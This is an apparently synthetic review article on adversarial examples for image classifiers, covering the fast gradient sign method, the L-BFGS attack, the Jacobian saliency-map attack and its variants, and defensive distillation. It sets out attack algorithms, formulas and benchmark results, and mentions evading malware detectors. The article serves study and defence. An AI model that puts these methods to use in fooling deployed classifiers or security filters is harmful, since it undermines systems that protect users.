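# Adversarial examples in deep learning: attacks and defences since the fast gradient sign method and the saliency-map attack

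## What adversarial examples are and how the fast gradient sign method finds them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually only slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it but a person would still judge it correctly. For example, a photograph of a panda with a faint pattern laid over it still looks like a panda to people, but an image classifier may label it a gibbon. Such errors can be a security risk. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes how an attacker could make a few small edits to a malicious program so that it still works but a malware detector classifies it as harmless. The errors are also a scientific puzzle, because they occur in networks that score very well on ordinary test images.

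Two early attacks on deep neural networks became models for later ones. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from December 2014, changes every pixel of an image a little, while the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from November 2015, changes a few pixels a lot. The problem is older than deep learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace it back at least to work on spam filters in 2004.

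### Scores, distances and attackers

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, called input features, with one for each pixel of a greyscale image and three for each pixel of a colour one, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. In this example, it is 5 − 3 = 2 if the top class is correct. The network misclassifies the input when the margin is negative.

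Researchers often use three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The most widely used version of ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, and researchers measure its size in three main ways. The L0 distance is the number of features that changed. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of each feature's squared change. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one feature. Two perturbations can have the same L2 distance but very different L0 and L-infinity distances. Turning 49 pixels of an MNIST digit from black to white gives an L0 distance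 of 49, an L2 distance of 7 and an L-infinity distance of 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.25 also gives an L2 distance of 7, but an L0 distance of 784 and an L-infinity distance of 0.25. The first picture would look speckled and the second faintly grey all over. Carlini and Wagner use all three distances and don't rank them, because they say none matches human perception perfectly.

Any claim about an attack or a defence also depends on a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or a different model, which is closer to the position of someone outside the company that runs the system. Vassilev and colleagues class attacks between these two as gray-box, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Researchers study the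 white-box case mostly because it shows how a model performs against the worst adversary. A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, and an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Targeted attacks are harder, and anyone who can run one against every wrong class can get an untargeted attack by keeping the result closest to the original input.

Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss is a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. During training, an algorithm computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each input feature, and adjusts the features slightly to increase it, as the MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification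 Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explain. Backpropagation computes both sets of derivatives, so the attack can use the same method as training.

### The first attack on deep networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and showed that deep image classifiers have them. Given an image x and a wrong class l, their attack searches for the perturbation r with the smallest L2 length such that the network assigns x + r to class l and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Biggio and colleagues independently published a similar gradient-based method the same year.

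For a deep network nobody can solve this problem exactly, so they replaced it with an easier one:

minimise c · |r| + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss here is low when the network gives the wrong class l a high probability, and the constant c controls the penalty for changing the image. A large c keeps the solution close to the original, possibly too close to be misclassified as l, while a small c produces a misclassified image that has changed more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues therefore tried a series of values of c to find the one that gave the closest misclassified image. They solved the problem with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm that estimates the loss function's curvature from successive gradients, and the attack is named after it.

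The method worked on every network and image tested. On AlexNet, the ImageNet classifier that had started the deep-learning boom a year earlier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet classified a row of quite different pictures, once distorted, as "ostrich". On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified every training image after an average distortion of 0.058, but random noise of nearly twice that size, 0.1, caused no errors. So the networks were fragile only in particular directions, which random noise almost never hits.

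Adversarial examples made for one network often fooled another, which researchers call transfer. To measure this, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples for a network trained on the first half caused 26.2% errors in a network with a different architecture trained on the same half, but only 5.9% in a network trained on the other half. Random noise of similar size caused about 2.4%. When they enlarged the same perturbations to a size of 0.1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size stayed below 3%. The smallest perturbation that fools one model is therefore a poor test of transfer, because a larger one in the same direction fools other models much more often, even a model that shares no training data with the first.

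The attack was slow because each adversarial example required running a full optimisation several times. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), who introduced a rival attack in *DeepFool*, timed this one on a laptop at more than 4 seconds for an MNIST image and more than 50 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on a larger network. FGSM took 20 and 180 milliseconds on the same two networks. At 4 seconds each, making one adversarial copy of each of MNIST's 60,000 training images takes nearly three days; at 20 milliseconds, it takes twenty minutes. FGSM's speed made it practical to train a network on adversarial examples, which have to be remade as the weights change.

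### From a linear score to the fast gradient sign method

The faster method came out of an argument about much simpler models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a linear score, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the products:

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker wants to raise this score and may change each input by at most a small amount ε (epsilon), which is a limit on the L-infinity distance. Changing input i by ηᵢ changes the score by wᵢηᵢ and leaves the other terms alone, so the attacker can settle the inputs one at a time. Where the weight is positive, raise the input by the full ε. Where it is negative, lower the input by ε. In symbols, η = ε · sign(w), where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. Every input then contributes ε times the absolute size of its weight, all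 in the same direction. If m is the mean absolute size of the weights, the total shift is

w · η = ε · m · n.

The shift in the score grows with the number of inputs even when the limit ε stays the same. If ε is 0.01 and the mean weight is 0.1, the score moves by 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1 with 1,000 inputs. With 100,000 inputs and the same mean weight, it moves by 100, though no input changes by more than a hundredth of its range. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has about 150,000 inputs.

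Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If the attacker picked each sign at random, the contributions would mostly cancel. With every weight at plus or minus 0.1, the typical shift would be about 0.03 for 1,000 inputs and 0.3 for 100,000. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same pattern on MNIST, where a well-chosen change fooled the network even though larger random noise did not.

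A deep network is not linear, but over a short enough distance its loss is approximately so. Write J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an input x whose correct class is y. For a small perturbation η,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y),

where ∇ₓJ is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input feature. This list now stands where the weights w stood before, and the same reasoning gives the best perturbation within the limit:

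η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker runs the image through the network, backpropagates the loss to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each derivative, moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign, and clips any value outside the permitted range. Because the method ignores the size of each derivative, a pixel with hardly any influence on the loss moves as far as the most influential one. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen wrong class and moves each pixel in the opposite direction.

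L-BFGS is a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. FGSM is a fixed-budget attack, which changes the input by a set distance ε and may not cause an error. In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out that a higher loss need not mean a wrong answer, and that the straight-line approximation can break down before the step ends. FGSM's perturbations can also be larger than necessary. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose ε just large enough for FGSM to fool an MNIST network on 90% of images, its perturbations were four times as long, in L2 distance, as those of L-BFGS. This measure favours L-BFGS, which minimises L2 distance while FGSM limits L-infinity distance, but Carlini and Wagner also interpret FGSM as designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change.

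### The results of 2014

In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues used the method with ε = 0.007 to alter a picture of a panda and fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the picture and reports that the network classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3%. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, they changed the 32-bit numbers that the network takes in, and the change is too small to alter the ordinary 8-bit picture. The demonstration therefore assumes that an attacker can write directly to the network's input, because saving the altered picture as a normal image file would remove the change.

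The MNIST measurements used a much larger budget, ε = 0.25, which is a quarter of the range from black to white and plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it by noting that MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. In the simplest case, a linear classifier that only had to tell 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a two-class linear model like this one, FGSM finds exactly the most damaging perturbation that the budget allows.

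With all ten digits, a softmax classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, misclassified fewer of them (89.4%) but with a higher average confidence (97.6%). On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of adversarial examples at ε = 0.1. Combining the predictions of twelve maxout networks barely helped, as the ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples when the attack took account of all twelve.

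Because FGSM takes little compute, Goodfellow and colleagues could also use it during training. In adversarial training, a model learns from adversarial examples made against its current weights. Their version gave equal weight to the loss on the ordinary image and the loss on its FGSM counterpart. The maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that a given attack fails to break, therefore rose from about 11% to about 82%. As a control, two versions of training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error rate on unaltered digits, which averaged 0.78% over five runs of an enlarged network.

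These numbers are historical, and Goodfellow and colleagues measured the 17.9% against the same one-step attack that they had used in training. It doesn't measure how the network would fare against an attacker who takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each, as iterated versions of FGSM soon did. Later adversarial training started from those stronger attacks, and by 2018 Mądry and colleagues were discouraging the use of FGSM for either attack or defence. In the 2014 results, adversarial examples made for the original network and transferred to the adversarially trained one caused 19.6% errors, slightly more than the 17.9% from attacking that network directly. This was a small warning, because an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who borrows examples from another. The gap is under two percentage points and might mean little by itself,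 but OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, later reported that transferred examples often succeeded against adversarially trained models where direct attacks failed.

### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that these examples sit in tiny pockets of the input space, extremely improbable yet close to almost every image, much as a rational number lies close to every real one. On that view, the extreme non-linearity of deep networks was a likely cause. But designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. Examples include maxout units and rectified linear units, which pass positive values through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Even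 networks of S-shaped sigmoid units are carefully tuned to operate mostly where the curve is almost straight. Such networks should then have the same weakness as the linear score, in which many tiny changes add up.

The hypothesis also offers an explanation for transfer. If the loss is nearly linear, the direction of a perturbation matters rather than the exact point where it ends, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions. Goodfellow and colleagues traced the logits of a maxout network along the FGSM direction for one image of a 4, and found that they rose and fell in nearly straight lines and that the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. They also argued that different networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier, and so share its errors. To test this, they gave adversarial examples from a deep maxout network to two shallow models. When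 both the maxout network and a softmax classifier erred, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near particular points and is much less linear. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed to explain a significant proportion of the shared mistakes, but not all of them. Later experiments tested the hypothesis more directly.

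## The saliency-map attack on handwritten digits

FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount. A year later, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) published the Jacobian-based saliency map attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. It searches for the few pixels with the most influence, sets them to full brightness and leaves the rest of the image alone. It is a targeted white-box attack designed to keep the L0 distance small. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences a network's prediction. Researchers had used such maps to visualise what networks respond to, and Papernot and colleagues adapted them to choose which pixels to change.

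### From the Jacobian to a saliency score

JSMA needs the whole Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input feature, whereas FGSM needs only the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. For an MNIST classifier the table has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries, each showing how the score of one class changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter. Papernot and colleagues called the table the forward derivative because they computed it layer by layer from input to output instead of backpropagating from a loss.

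"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" first illustrates the attack on a tiny network with two inputs, trained to compute the logical AND. Its output should be 1 only when both inputs round to 1. The trained network's output was nearly flat over most inputs but rose steeply along a narrow band. It was 0.11 at the point (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), although both points round to (1, 0) and should give 0. The derivatives are large only near this band, so an attacker who knows them can skip the regions where small changes have little effect.

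For a classifier, the attacker chooses a target class t and computes two numbers for each pixel i. The first, αᵢ, is the derivative of the target's score with respect to that pixel. The second, βᵢ, is the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' scores. Brightening a useful pixel should raise the target's score and lower the total of the others, so the adversarial saliency map gives each pixel the score

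S(i) = αᵢ · |βᵢ| if αᵢ > 0 and βᵢ < 0, and S(i) = 0 otherwise.

To darken pixels instead, the attacker reverses both sign conditions. Papernot and colleagues wrote the formula in terms of probabilities but used logits in their experiments, because the softmax function produced extreme derivatives that made the maps less accurate.

### Pairs of pixels

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs, in which one pixel can make up for a minor flaw in the other. In Papernot and colleagues' example, the first pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1. It would raise the target's score a lot, but it fails the second condition because it would also slightly raise the total of the others. The second pixel has α = −0.5 and β = −6, and fails the first condition. Together they have α = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 and β = 0.1 − 6 = −5.9, so the pair passes both conditions and scores 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

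The full attack repeats these steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian of the logits for the current image.
2. Add up the α values and the β values for every pair of available pixels, and discard any pair that fails a sign condition.
3. Set both pixels of the highest-scoring pair to 1, which is full brightness.
4. Remove these two pixels from the available ones.
5. Classify the new image, and stop if the network predicts the target class.

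The attack also stops, unsuccessfully, if it runs out of pixels or reaches a limit on the number of changes. In the main experiments this limit was 14.5% of the pixels, which allows 56 steps of two pixels each, or 112 pixels. Papernot and colleagues chose this limit because higher ones hardly increased the success rate. They also tried brightening pixels by less than the full amount, but the attack then had to change more of them.

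### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits, which classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They made 270,000 attempts, trying to turn each of 30,000 images into each of the nine other digits. The attack reached the target class in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 out of 784. Each attempt took less than a second. Turning 32 pixels from black to white gives an L2 distance of about 5.7, close to the maximum of 7 for FGSM at ε = 0.25. However, JSMA had to reach a chosen class, while FGSM's results on MNIST counted any error.

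Darkening pixels worked less well, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, although the successful attempts changed slightly fewer pixels (3.62%). Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing ink also removes information the network needs to recognise a digit. Most of an MNIST image is also already black, which leaves few pixels to darken. The low success rate seems to come mainly from difficult targets. When Wiyatno and colleagues counted only the easiest target class for each image, darkening succeeded every time and changed 32.1 pixels on average.

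Papernot and colleagues also ran the attack on a black image, once for each target digit. The results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly resembled the target, so at least some of the pixels the map selects belong to the shape a person would draw.

Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were the hardest and 0, 8 and 9 the easiest. This is roughly what one would expect from an attack that can only add ink, since a 1 has very little of it. Pairs of digits differed mostly in how many pixels had to change before the network stopped predicting the original class. After that, reaching the target took a similar number of further changes for every pair.

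To measure these differences, Papernot and colleagues defined the hardness of turning source class s into target class t as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε here stands for the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. They ran the attack with nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, plotted the average change against the success rate, and took the area under the curve. A larger area means that the attacker has to change more pixels.

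Hardness is only known after an attack, so they also proposed a measure that a defender could compute beforehand. The adversarial distance from an image to a target class is 1 minus the share of features with a positive saliency score at the first step. If 196 of the 784 pixels have a positive score, the distance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Their experiments used pairs of pixels instead of single ones. They proposed the smallest distance over many images and targets as a measure of a network's robustness. As evidence, they visually compared a grid of adversarial distances with a grid of hardness values for all pairs of digits. They didn't report a correlation or test another network. The distance also ignores how much each pixel helps the attack, so a network with a few very influential pixels would look robust.

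Papernot and colleagues first tried to defend against the attack by adding 18,000 JSMA examples to the training set and training a new network. They made all these examples in advance, unlike in adversarial training. The attack's success rate fell by only 7.2%, though the average change it made to an image grew by 37.5%.

### The human study

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to test whether people still read the altered digits correctly. Each participant looked at three images and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. The study's three groups add up to 461 people, so either some people took part more than once or one of the numbers is wrong.

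The first group saw unaltered digits and classified 95.3% of them correctly. The second group saw digits in which the attack had set various numbers of pixels to full brightness. They classified about 90% correctly when less than 14.29% of the pixels had changed (112 pixels, the most the attack could change in the main experiments), but only 71% above that threshold. A third group saw digits whose pixels had changed by different amounts. They read these about as well as unaltered digits when the pixels had changed by at most 0.7, but their accuracy fell to about 90% when pixels went all the way to black or white.

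These results support a weaker conclusion than the paper's claim that people cannot perceive the perturbation, because participants had only to name the digit, not to say whether the image looked altered. White specks on a black background are easy to see. Papernot and colleagues also found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the altered digits than in the originals, so a simple program could have detected the attack on MNIST. The 97.10% success rate counts only the network's errors, so it includes some digits that people would misread too.

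### What the attacker wants and knows

The same paper contains one of the first threat-model taxonomies for deep learning, which ranks attackers by their goals and knowledge. The easiest goal is to reduce the network's confidence, and the next is to make it choose any wrong class (an untargeted attack). The two hardest goals involve a class the attacker chooses. In what Papernot and colleagues call targeted misclassification, the attacker may submit any input, such as a pattern of specks that the network classifies as a digit. In source/target misclassification, the attacker must start from a particular input, such as an image of a 3, and make the network classify it as the chosen class. Most later papers call this second case a targeted attack.

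An attacker at the strongest of the five levels of knowledge knows the training data, the training method and the network itself. At the second level, called "network architecture" in the taxonomy, the attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights but not the training data. At the third, the attacker has only data similar to the training data, and can use it to train a substitute network. At the fourth, the attacker has an oracle, so they can submit inputs and see the network's outputs. At the weakest level, the attacker has a collection of inputs and outputs but can't choose the inputs. The first two levels are white-box, and the others are forms of black-box access.

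JSMA has the hardest goal in the taxonomy and assumes the second level of knowledge. Papernot and colleagues regarded earlier gradient attacks as needing more knowledge because they use the training loss. In practice the difference is small, because someone with the weights can choose a suitable loss function without knowing the original. The taxonomy was more useful as a list of open problems, since most of its combinations of goal and knowledge had no published attack in 2015. The oracle attacker in particular soon received a lot of attention.

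### The same linear score under three distances

JSMA and FGSM look very different, but both use derivatives to decide what to change, and much of the difference between them comes from the distance that each one limits. The linear score from the argument for FGSM makes this clear. Suppose that a score has four inputs with weights 4, 2, −2 and 1, that every input starts at 0.5, and that the attacker wants to raise the score. The best change depends on the limit:

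| Limit | Best change | Change to the four inputs | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity distance of 0.1 | Move every input by 0.1, in the direction of its weight's sign | +0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.9 |
| L2 distance of 0.2 | Move every input in proportion to its weight | +0.16, +0.08, −0.08, +0.04 | 1.0 |
| L0 distance of 1 | Move the most effective input as far as it can go | +0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 |

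The first two changes have the same L2 length. The third has a larger effect, but it is two and a half times as long. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) compares the effect of a sparse attack on an image to salt-and-pepper noise, and that of a dense attack to a slight blur.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived the first two rules from a single formula for the best change to a linearised loss. For the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes, they found that the best change puts the entire allowed amount on the input with the largest derivative. However, pixels must stay within a permitted range, and *Mind the box* (2021) shows that the best L1 step under this constraint changes several inputs, with the number depending on both the gradient and the image. *GeoDA*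 (2020) applies a similar idea in a black-box attack. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat and pushes the inputs with the largest weights to their limits, changing only as many as it needs to reach the boundary.

For the L0 distance, the best inputs to change are those with the largest product of weight and the distance the input can still move. An input at 0.9 with a weight of 4 can add only 0.4 to the score. An input at 0.5 with a weight of 2 can add 1, so it is the better choice.

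JSMA follows the general L0 rule of changing a few influential inputs as far as possible, but the pixels it scores highest are not always the best ones. In the simplest case, with a target class and one other class, brightening a pixel changes the target's logit at a rate of α and the other's at a rate of β, so it closes the gap between them at a rate of α − β. JSMA instead ranks pixels by the product α · |β|. A pixel with α = 5 and β = −5 scores 25 and closes the gap at a rate of 10, while a pixel with α = 11 and β = −1 scores only 11 but closes it at a rate of 12. The sign conditions can exclude an even better pixel. One with α = 20 and β = 1 closes the gap at a rate of 19 but scores zero.

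With ten classes, β gives equal weight to all nine non-target classes, although the target class only has to outscore the highest-scoring of them. The score also does not account for how much a pixel's value can still change, so JSMA may use part of its L0 budget on a pixel that is already almost white.

Some of these problems disappear if the attacker uses probabilities instead of logits. Probabilities sum to 1, so their derivatives with respect to any pixel sum to zero, and β = −α. The two sign conditions become one, and the score becomes α². JSMA then picks the two pixels that most increase the target's probability. The usual loss for targeted FGSM is the negative logarithm of that probability, so ranking the pixels by its gradient gives the same order. In this version, JSMA brightens the two highest-ranked pixels and then recomputes the gradient, while FGSM moves all the pixels once.

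*Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) compared the probability and logit versions of the attack on the easiest target class for each image. On MNIST, the probability version changed 17.9 pixels on average and the logit version 52.0. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 15.5 and 42.2. Papernot and colleagues had reported better results with logits. Differences between the networks may explain part of the disagreement, because the probability version fails when softmax derivatives become vanishingly small, as they do after defensive distillation. On ordinary networks, though, using logits seems to have made the attack less efficient.

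### The cost of a greedy search

On an MNIST image, the first step of JSMA compares 784 × 783 / 2 = 306,936 pairs of inputs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs and about 4.7 million pairs, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 11 billion pairs. The attack repeats the search at every step and also needs derivatives for every class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

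Norton and Qi (2017), in *Adversarial-Playground*, needed a faster version of JSMA for a website where visitors could generate attacks. They considered only pixel pairs in which at least one pixel ranked near the top by its derivative for the target class. With at most 20% of pixels changed, ordinary JSMA succeeded on 86.7% of MNIST images and took 0.81 seconds per image. Requiring at least one pixel of each pair to be in the top 15% gave the same success rate and reduced the time to 0.48 seconds. With the top 30%, the success rate rose to 89.6%, so searching every pair for the highest score doesn't guarantee the best attack. The time hardly changed between the top 10% and the top 30%, so other computations probably took up most of the remaining time.

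JSMA is also greedy. At each step it takes the pair of pixels that scores highest and never restores a pixel to its original value, which Papernot and colleagues describe as a best-first search without backtracking. This would be harmless for a single linear score, where each input's effect is independent of the others. In a deep network, the derivatives change with the image, so a pixel that looked useful at the third step may contribute nothing by the fifteenth. A derivative describes only the effect of a small change, while JSMA moves a black pixel across its entire range. JSMA recomputes the Jacobian after each pair, which corrects later choices but not earlier ones.

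Removing used pixels does prevent JSMA from choosing the same pixel twice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that sparse attacks can get stuck if they keep choosing an input that has already reached its limit.

### Non-targeted and maximal versions

In the original attack, the attacker must choose a target class and whether to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu's non-targeted version doesn't require a target class. It selects pixels that lower the score of the correct class and raise the others, and stops once the image is misclassified in any way. Their maximal version requires neither choice. At each step it tests both brightening and darkening on every pair of pixels for every class, and makes the change with the highest saliency score.

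On MNIST, Wiyatno and colleagues report that the non-targeted version changes 17.6 pixels on average and the maximal version 14.9, both with a 100% success rate. The size of the improvement over the original attack is less clear. Their survey gives 34.8 pixels for the original on the easiest target class, but the 2018 paper gives 17.9 for a very similar network and describes the non-targeted version as slightly slower than the original. The maximal version changed the fewest pixels on MNIST in both sources, but on CIFAR-10 the 2018 paper reports that it changed 19.1 on average, against 15.5 for the original.

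Wiyatno and Xu also tried smaller steps, changing a pixel by 0.1 at a time and by at most 0.5 in total. The maximal version then changed about twice as many MNIST pixels, 31.5 on average, but the L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71 and the attack still succeeded on 98.2% of the images. An attacker using JSMA can therefore make fainter changes by altering more pixels.

### Weighted and Taylor versions

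Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, address two of the flaws in the saliency score. They start with an image that a network assigns to class 1 with probability 0.5, class 2 with 0.49, class 3 with 0.01 and all other classes with zero. An attacker who wants the network to choose class 2 should try to reduce the probability of class 1, but JSMA gives equal weight to every class other than the target, even those whose probability is already zero.

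Their weighted JSMA multiplies each non-target class's derivative by that class's probability. The justification comes from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability:

∂ log Fₜ / ∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · ∂Zₜ / ∂xᵢ − Σₖ Fₖ · ∂Zₖ / ∂xᵢ,

where F stands for probabilities, Z for logits, and the sum covers every class k except the target. The weights Fₖ appear in the formula by themselves. Apart from its sign, this is also the gradient that targeted FGSM uses, so the weighted version brings JSMA closer to it, although it still multiplies the two parts where the formula subtracts them. Taylor JSMA uses the same weights and also multiplies each pixel's derivatives by 1 − xᵢ, the distance that the pixel can still move before it is fully white.

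Combey and colleagues attacked every correctly classified test image, with each of the nine wrong classes as a target:

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST inputs changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| Weighted JSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| Taylor JSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

The averages probably understate the improvement, because they cover only successful attempts and the newer versions also succeed on difficult images where the original fails. The newer versions need fewer steps, so they are faster when run on one image at a time. Attacking 1,000 MNIST images took 3,964 seconds with JSMA and 2,797 with Taylor JSMA. In large batches all three took about 250 seconds, since a batch runs until its slowest image has finished. A much slower sparse attack by Carlini and Wagner changed only about 25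 inputs on a small sample of CIFAR-10 images.

The original attack's success rate here is about ten percentage points lower than in 2015, because Combey and colleagues attacked a different network. Its test accuracy was almost the same (99.49%, compared with 99.41% in 2015), but it fitted its training images more closely. When they trained a slightly less accurate network, JSMA succeeded on 96.7% of 1,000 images. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the attack and the dataset are the same. Differences in code can add to the problem. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) give this as a reason for publishing standard versions of JSMA, FGSM and other attacks. Combey and colleagues used that library's version of JSMA.

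Combey and colleagues also compared a non-targeted Taylor JSMA with FGSM, this time without limiting the number of changed pixels. On MNIST, Taylor JSMA fooled the network on every image, with an average L2 distance of 3.49. FGSM succeeded on 93.2% of images with an average distance of 12.80, but they had chosen the ε that gave the best success rate, 0.75, which was three times the value used in the 2014 experiments. On CIFAR-10, where they used an ε of 0.05, FGSM had a smaller L2 distance than Taylor JSMA (2.74 against 2.93) but succeeded on 88.2% of images, while Taylor JSMA succeeded on all of them. FGSM was also much faster.

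In 2015, Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why JSMA should not work well on larger networks. Five years later, Combey and colleagues recommended their improved versions of the attack only for small images, because saliency maps take too much computation when the input is large.

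## The Carlini–Wagner attack and the failure of defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published both JSMA and a defence against it in November 2015. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that a training method called defensive distillation cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Nine months later, Carlini and Wagner fooled distilled networks on every image they tried. On ordinary networks, their new attacks also changed far fewer pixels than JSMA did.

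### Training at a high temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one, which learns to reproduce the large network's probabilities. In defensive distillation the two networks are the same size. The method uses a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T first:

Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T),

where z stands for logits and F for probabilities. Ordinary softmax has a temperature of 1. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 1, but 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 at T = 10. At T = 100 all three are close to a third.

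Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature.
2. Run this network on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities, which are called soft labels.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

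A soft label carries more information than an ordinary one. For a badly written 7, it might give a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1, while the ordinary label demands complete certainty. Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to stop the second network from fitting its training images too closely, so that its output would change more slowly around each image. They also derived how the probabilities respond to an input xⱼ:

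∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ / T) · Σₖ Fₖ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₖ/∂xⱼ).

If the logits stay the same, a higher temperature makes these derivatives smaller. But the finished network runs at T = 1, and training at a high temperature changes the logits. Papernot and colleagues argued intuitively that the weights would preserve the lower sensitivity, and they left a formal analysis to future work.

They tested the defence by running JSMA on 100 images from each dataset, with all nine wrong classes as targets and a limit of 112 changed inputs:

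| Training temperature | JSMA success on MNIST | JSMA success on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. Distillation at T = 1 barely helped, so the protection came from raising the temperature.

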